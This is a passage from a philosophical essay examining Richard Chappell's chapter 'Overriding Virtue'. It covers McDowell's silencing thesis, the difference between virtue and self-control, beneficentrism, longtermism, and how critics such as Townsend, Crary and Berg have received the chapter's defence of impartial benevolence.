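John McDowell's version of the distinction is stricter still. He thinks that when virtue clearly requires an action, the reasons against it are "silenced altogether" for the virtuous person. They no longer count as reasons for her, so she has nothing to outweigh. If a brave soldier had to weigh the danger as a reason to run away, McDowell asks, why should we not suppose that he felt some inclination to run? On this view, anyone who has to override a contrary feeling is at best self-controlled. McDowell was not writing about charitable giving, but his objection applies naturally to a trait that Chappell defines by its power to override.

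Chappell could reply that silencing occurs only when virtue clearly requires a particular action, and he never claims that the donor would be wrong to give to the kitchen. He could also deny that she is resisting a temptation, because the hunger of the people inside is a moral reason to help them, and it remains one even when others are in greater need.

Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, discusses a case of Marcia Baron's that supports this reply. A man arrives at an accident where his wife is in pain but not in danger, while a stranger will die without immediate help. He ought to help the stranger first, but he could reasonably feel frustrated or sad about leaving his wife. Haug argues that such feelings normally bring an urge to act, and that a loving husband cannot switch off the urge on the rare occasion when he should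 not follow it. If doing the right thing can involve a real loss, virtue and self-control differ only in degree. Similarly, we want good people to respond to hunger when they see it, and it would be strange if the donor could stop responding at the kitchen door. Gillard, in *Aristotle on Virtuous Disharmony*, reads Aristotle as allowing mixed feelings when virtue requires people to act against their ordinarily virtuous dispositions.

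Other philosophers think a virtuous person can feel sad about what she gives up without feeling any urge to choose it. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, defends McDowell by arguing that silencing affects only a person's reasoning about what to do. An honest shopkeeper who can save his business only by cheating may mourn its loss, though he sees no reason to cheat. Schuster (2020), in *Complex Harmony*, describes Veronica, who is judging an art competition that her insecure daughter has entered with a weak piece. Veronica hates to disappoint her daughter but is not tempted to favour her. A mother who was tempted but resisted would be merely self-controlled. If Vigani and Schuster are right, a virtuous donor could feel sad as she passed the soup kitchen without being inclined to stop. But Chappell says the outweighed interest should continue to exert "some emotional and motivational pressure".

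Schuster's argument is less convincing when applied to the donor. Veronica can spare her daughter's feelings only by cheating, and a good person would not be drawn to an act she saw as cheating. The donor's alternative is to feed hungry people. Schuster might describe this as feeding a few people while more suffer elsewhere, much as he treats a similar example from Stohr's *Moral Cacophony* (2003), in which an employer must dismiss some of her staff to save her company. Stohr argues that the employer ought to find this painful. Schuster answers that a virtuous employer would understand that keeping the staff means ruining everyone, and so would not be moved to keep them. But he is less sure about a general who must send soldiers to certain death, and concedes that an urge to protect them might not make her less virtuous. The same doubt applies to the donor, who also leaves people without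 help.

Chappell says in a note that even an ideal agent should feel sympathy for the nearby few, though her greater sympathy for the distant many would outweigh it. If he is right, feeling torn is not in itself a defect, so the donor's regret doesn't count against her. Her reliance on strength of will still might, because she feels the most sympathy for the people at the soup kitchen and has to act against it. An ideal agent would already feel the most sympathy for the people in greatest need.

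Chappell can say that this is why he offers abstract benevolence as a virtue for imperfect people. An Aristotelian could say the same of self-control, which is good to have until one no longer needs it. In a later essay, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell says that an ideal agent would simply want to do the right thing for the right reasons, a thought he credits to Aristotle. By that standard, the donor should hope to acquire Russell's abstract sympathy, and to rely on overriding her sympathy for people nearby only until she does. Chappell ends his chapter by describing someone who is fully moved by the needs of those nearby but "moved all the more strongly by the greater needs of others". Unless "moved" means only that her reasons prevail, this description fits the ideal agent better than the imperfect donor he set out to defend.

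## The chapter in Chappell's defence of effective altruism, and its reception

In "Overriding Virtue", Chappell writes about beneficence without using the phrase "effective altruism". He leaves readers to connect beneficence with the movement named on the book's cover. He defends the movement directly in later work, and has twice returned to the chapter to answer people who think it is wrong to put distant needs first.

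### Utilitarianism without the controversial parts

His general defence rests on a view he calls beneficentrism. He coined the word in a blog post, *Beneficentrism* (2021), for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important. In the revised post of 2022 he says that it is really important to help others "however distant or different from us they may be", and the definition now adds that promoting the general welfare should be among one's central life projects. He was still presenting his ethics under this name in a 2025 interview, *Why Philosophy?*

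Chappell also describes beneficentrism as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Like impartial beneficence, it leaves room for rights and for limits on what we must give. A beneficentrist only has to accept that the numbers count, and therefore that helping others immensely is immensely important. Chappell thinks almost all of utilitarianism's important practical implications follow from this much weaker claim.

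Chappell moves from beneficentrism to effective altruism by appealing to what it is fitting to care about, and makes no claim about obligation here. He argues that we should care about what is important, that helping others is important, and that effective altruism is the attempt to act on that concern. In the chapter he judges character in the same way, asking whether a trait fits the values at stake. The post also illustrates the opposite character with the remark attributed to Stalin that one death is a tragedy and a million deaths are a statistic. Russell's abstract sympathy is the capacity to find the million deaths tragic too.

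But a person can be a beneficentrist and still give to the soup kitchen first. The journalist Matt Yglesias, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025), likes beneficentrism because he thinks it deals with 95 per cent of the difficulties people have with utilitarianism. As he understands it, you can care more about your fellow citizens than about people on the other side of the world, provided that you care somewhat about the general welfare and do something about it. Chappell's definition permits this because it is compatible with many views about partiality. But Chappell thinks that partiality belongs in other areas of life, such as parenting, and that beneficence should stay impartial. The chapter begins with that norm of impartiality, which beneficentrism does not imply. So the view Yglesias likes is weaker than the one Chappell needs to argue that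 the donor should pass over the soup kitchen.

Some readers reject even the weaker view. Lele (2024, *In defence of moral laxity*) recalls answering Chappell's invitation to disagree by defending a relatively strong partiality against beneficentrism.

*Why Not Effective Altruism?* fills a gap in the chapter, where Chappell said that any special duties to fellow citizens would come before beneficence but did not say how large those duties might be. In the later paper, he considers someone who thinks it more important for Americans to protect their compatriots from racism than to protect Nigerians from malaria. He suggests that she could satisfy her special obligations first and then take up effective altruism, assuming those obligations are limited and not too demanding. He does not argue for this assumption, which the chapter needed, but he adds that neglecting the greater plight of the global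 poor would surely be indecent, whatever we owe locally.

The same paper applies the chapter's point about salience to groups. Oxfam GB's chief executive, Mark Goldring, had objected that if the charity worked only where schooling was cheap, as in Bangladesh, it would abandon the children of South Sudan. Chappell supposes that, for the same money, Oxfam could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 more in Bangladesh. Some children will go without schooling either way, but choosing South Sudan leaves out 900 more. He suspects that by helping every salient group we persuade ourselves that we have helped everyone.

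Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but Goldring could use the word "abandon" without getting the arithmetic wrong. According to the chapter, the interests of the 100 children in South Sudan would be outweighed but not cancelled, so an official who chose Bangladesh ought to regret what happened to them. Chappell could have agreed with Goldring's discomfort while rejecting his policy. He grants that ideally we would help everyone, but he says nothing about how the official should feel.

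### Townsend's charge of fanaticism

In 2023 the philosopher Mary Townsend wrote that any morality that prioritises the distant, whether the distant poor or the distant future, is a "theoretical-fanaticism". She thought such a morality cares more about its own intellectual triumph and keeping its hands clean than about what happens to human beings.

Chappell (2024), in *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, replies that distant people are human beings too. Someone who cares about all human beings and learns that she can often do more for the distant poor may put them first for good reasons. This defeats a claim about *any* such morality, but Townsend could still be right about particular people. Chappell allows in a note that effective altruists, like their critics, probably have mixed motives.

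He then cites "Overriding Virtue" for a stronger claim. Putting the homeless person in front of you ahead of distant children dying of malaria, he says, shows "a failure of empathy" rather than virtue, because you feel for the people you see and not for those you don't. A more virtuous person would use her abstract benevolence to compensate. Chappell calls it "a form of moral self-indulgence" to favour the lesser need simply because it is more salient.

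In 2019 Chappell was mainly defending the donor who gives abroad, and he concluded that she need not lack compassion. Five years later he is criticising the donor who gives at home. Slote had accused anyone who would let the trapped miners die of deficient empathy, and Chappell now turns that accusation against people who put the most visible need first.

The accusation is less damaging than it sounds, because according to the chapter the donor who gives abroad usually has the same failing. She too feels most for the man outside the shelter, which is why she needs abstract benevolence. The two donors may be equally empathetic, but the one who gives abroad corrects for her bias.

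"Self-indulgence" is harder to justify. Chappell had also used the word in the chapter, against Slote's view of the miners. Someone who buys a homeless man dinner is usually thinking about his hunger. Her sympathy moves her to help him, but that doesn't mean she is helping him for the sake of her sympathy. The word fits better in a note to *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, where Chappell applies it to people who would rather help in person even if they did less good that way, since that preference is at least partly about themselves.

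In that paper he also says that it is generally unreasonable to criticise someone merely because the excellent cause she supported was not the best one. She may be entirely praiseworthy, just less so than she could have been. The two positions are compatible if Chappell means only that the person who helps the homeless man falls short of an ideal, and in 2024 he says that nobody should consider such self-indulgence "ideally virtuous". But most of us fall short of that ideal most of the time, and we don't usually call each other self-indulgent for it.

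The donor's discomfort has since almost disappeared. In 2019 Chappell said that she should feel torn and that her decision should not be "entirely comfortable". In 2024 he remarks in passing that it is good to feel for the people you see, and he says no more about what she owes to those she passes over. This is a pity, because the chapter contained a better reply to Townsend than the one Chappell took from it. Townsend had accused people like the donor of not wanting to get their hands dirty, but a donor who looks at the man outside the shelter, knows what he loses by her choice and regrets it has not spared herself much discomfort.

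Townsend also thought it a mistake to keep looking for something praiseworthy in effective altruism after its failures. To her, this amounted to admiring an ineffective altruist. Chappell argues that if MacAskill's efforts led to disaster in a way nobody could have predicted, that would not make MacAskill a bad person. This seems plainly right, and it relies on the distinction between judging acts and judging agents that Chappell and Yetter-Chappell had drawn in "Virtue and Salience". But it does not show that any actual effective altruist has good will.

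### Future people

Townsend's complaint covered the distant future as well as the distant poor. Chappell's answer covers both, though he says only that we can "perhaps" do more for the future. He had discussed the future at greater length in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, where he defends longtermism, the idea that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Critics ask how anyone can think about future millennia while people are suffering now. Chappell compares them to people who ask how you can think about distant countries when there is a homeless person right in front of you, and he refers readers to "Overriding Virtue" for his discussion of the latter question. He argues that distance in time seems no more significant in itself than distance in space.

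The chapter had already relied on this when it put future miners ahead of trapped ones. But future miners will exist whether or not the company buys the safety devices, whereas most of the people longtermists have in mind will never exist if humanity dies out. Someone who does nothing to prevent extinction has not failed to feel for these people, since there will be no such people to feel for, and nobody can have a separate desire for the welfare of each of them. So it is hard to describe indifference to extinction as a failure of empathy, except towards the people the catastrophe would kill.

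Chappell recognises that the difference between improving lives and enabling them to exist is more serious than distance in time, and he deals with it separately. He proposes that we have strong reasons to care about people who exist anyway, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into existence. With enough lives at stake, the weaker reasons could together be very important. He also argues that if we were neutral about future lives, we would have to regard the prospect of utopia as no better than that of a barren rock. These arguments concern the value of outcomes and don't depend on the chapter's account of sympathy and its biases. If they succeed, a person with abstract benevolence should be willing to act on them.

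### Reviews and citations

Few philosophers have discussed the chapter in print. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists two works that cite it, and neither examines Chappell's argument. The list is incomplete, since it omits his own 2023 paper.

The longest comment by a reviewer is part of a paragraph in Berg (2020), *Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer, Effective Altruism*. Berg asks whether effective altruism is a project that people may choose to join or a moral claim about what they ought to do. MacAskill says it is a project, but Berg points out that his own surveys are mixed. In 2015, 80 per cent of the movement's leaders agreed with him, while in 2017 more than half of its members described effective altruism as a duty or obligation. If it is only a project, she says, it might be helpful to know which virtues would help one carry it out. If it is a moral claim, the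 question is more pressing, because a person might be doing wrong by failing to develop abstract benevolence.

This treats abstract benevolence chiefly as a means to the project, and Chappell explicitly refuses to select virtues by their usefulness. He also bases the chapter on the norm of impartial beneficence, which is a moral claim whatever the movement decides about itself. Berg is right that the stakes would be higher if we had a duty to acquire the trait. But her two options leave out Chappell's later position that taking part in effective altruism is morally better than not taking part, whether or not it is obligatory. On that view, someone who lacks abstract benevolence is a less good person than she might be, but she hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

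Balfour (2021), in *Greaves, H & Pummer, T (eds.) Effective Altruism*, does not mention the chapter. He says he will not discuss every contribution, and he focuses on the definition of effective altruism, decision theory, systemic change and the relationship between donors and recipients.

One of the two citing works, *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* (Clark and Pummer 2019), is by Chappell's editor and a colleague. It replies to the philosopher Larry Temkin, who imagines a woman named Uhuru passing a reservoir in which a child is drowning. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in with it on, chemicals from its battery will very slightly harm a million people. Clark and Pummer suggest that we may want her to dive in because she is face to face with the child, whether or not this produces the best outcome. A footnote lists Chappell's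 chapter among discussions of distance and salience.

They end with a message from Temkin that is more relevant to the chapter. He told them that he thinks pursuing effective altruism is permissible and laudable, but doubts that a truly good person would generally be motivated by it. They reply only that they would go further and advocate its wider adoption. Chappell's chapter suggests a fuller answer, that a good person can have many motives, including sympathy for whoever is in front of her, and still let impartial reasons decide where her charitable money goes.

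Miller (2021), in *80,000 Hours for the Common Good*, assesses effective altruism from the standpoint of Thomas Aquinas. He first cites Chappell as evidence that effective altruists have begun to address individual character. Later he pairs abstract benevolence with Aquinas's virtue of liberality to commend giving more than duty requires. This use is looser than Chappell's definition, which concerns which needs a person puts first rather than how much she should give, so even a miser who gives very little could have abstract benevolence.

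Miller's account of Aquinas on almsgiving is closer to Chappell's subject. Aquinas allowed that people close to the giver have some claim on her, but he gave more weight to need than to closeness. On this much older account of virtue, a good person may pass over a nearby need to meet a greater one. Miller adds, however, that Thomists do not think human happiness can be added up across people. They can put one starving stranger abroad ahead of a hungry neighbour, but it is less clear that they can put 15 future miners ahead of ten trapped ones, since all 25 need the same thing and the only reason to favour the future miners is that there are more of them.

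### Abstraction, proportion and usefulness

The philosophers whose work bears most directly on Chappell's thesis do not mention it. Crary charges in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that the abstract standpoint shuts out virtue. She also has an argument about knowledge, which Miller reports. She thinks that we learn to recognise values through engagement with the world, and that only someone with a sense of the suffering caused by racist and sexist abuse can see that abuse clearly. Crary (2024) was no less critical in a later debate on *Open to Debate*, where she said that effective altruism should be abandoned, partly because its idea of evidence is so technical, relying on randomised trials and the metrics of welfare economics.

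Chappell has replied to the claim by Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen that effective altruists cannot address long-standing structural injustice because they cannot quantify it. He answers that effective altruists can use any kind of evidence, including the historical record of civil rights activism. If the total evidence suggests that working for systemic change would do more good than the alternatives, he argues, effective altruists should support it, and if it does not, the critics have no basis for preferring it. *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (Chappell 2023), his review of the three critics' edited volume, has the subtitle "Critical Essays that demonstrate the need for Effective Altruism".

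None of this answers the charge about virtue. Chappell comes closest in *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, where he imagines a virtue ethicist who thinks the central virtue is impartial benevolence that is sensitive to the numbers involved. She would presumably be committed to the principles of effective altruism, so those principles do not rule out virtue ethics as such. Chappell admits that if she thought benevolence was the *only* virtue, her view would simply be utilitarianism.

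Crary could object that this imaginary ethicist has merely relabelled the abstract standpoint as a virtue. But her argument about knowledge doesn't count against Chappell's donor. Even if nobody can understand hunger without spending time with hungry people, it doesn't follow that those people should eat first. A donor could learn what hunger is at the soup kitchen and then give abroad *because* of what she learned there. To condemn this donor, Crary would have to show that we also learn whom to put first by engaging with people, and that the people we have engaged with come first.

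Glen Pettigrove argues that virtuous responses need not be proportional to the value of what they respond to. This threatens Chappell's case against the pull of salience, which assumes that they should be, at least for benevolence. If Pettigrove is right, a person who devotes herself to one homeless man may be responding to him as well as anyone could, even though others need her more. This is plausible for love, since we don't expect a good friend to distribute her affection according to merit. Benevolence seems different, because it is a concern for people's welfare, and someone who cared no more about a thousand deaths than about one would seem to lack that concern. Chappell could therefore require proportionality only of benevolence, but he would then have to say why benevolence should prevail when it conflicts with love for a particular stranger.

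Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola are closer to Chappell. In *Virtues for Real World Utilitarians*, on a website whose introduction to utilitarianism Chappell co-wrote, they recommend six virtues to utilitarians. These include moderate altruism, which partly overcomes our selfishness, moral expansiveness, or care for distant beneficiaries, and a focus on always choosing the most effective ways to help. Someone with both moral expansiveness and this focus on effectiveness would usually do what Chappell's donor does.

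But Schubert and Caviola choose their virtues partly by asking which are feasible and would do the most good, whereas Chappell asks which are fitting. If feeling torn made donors give less, Schubert and Caviola would have a reason to advise against it, but for Chappell the drop in giving would not show that the feeling was unfitting.
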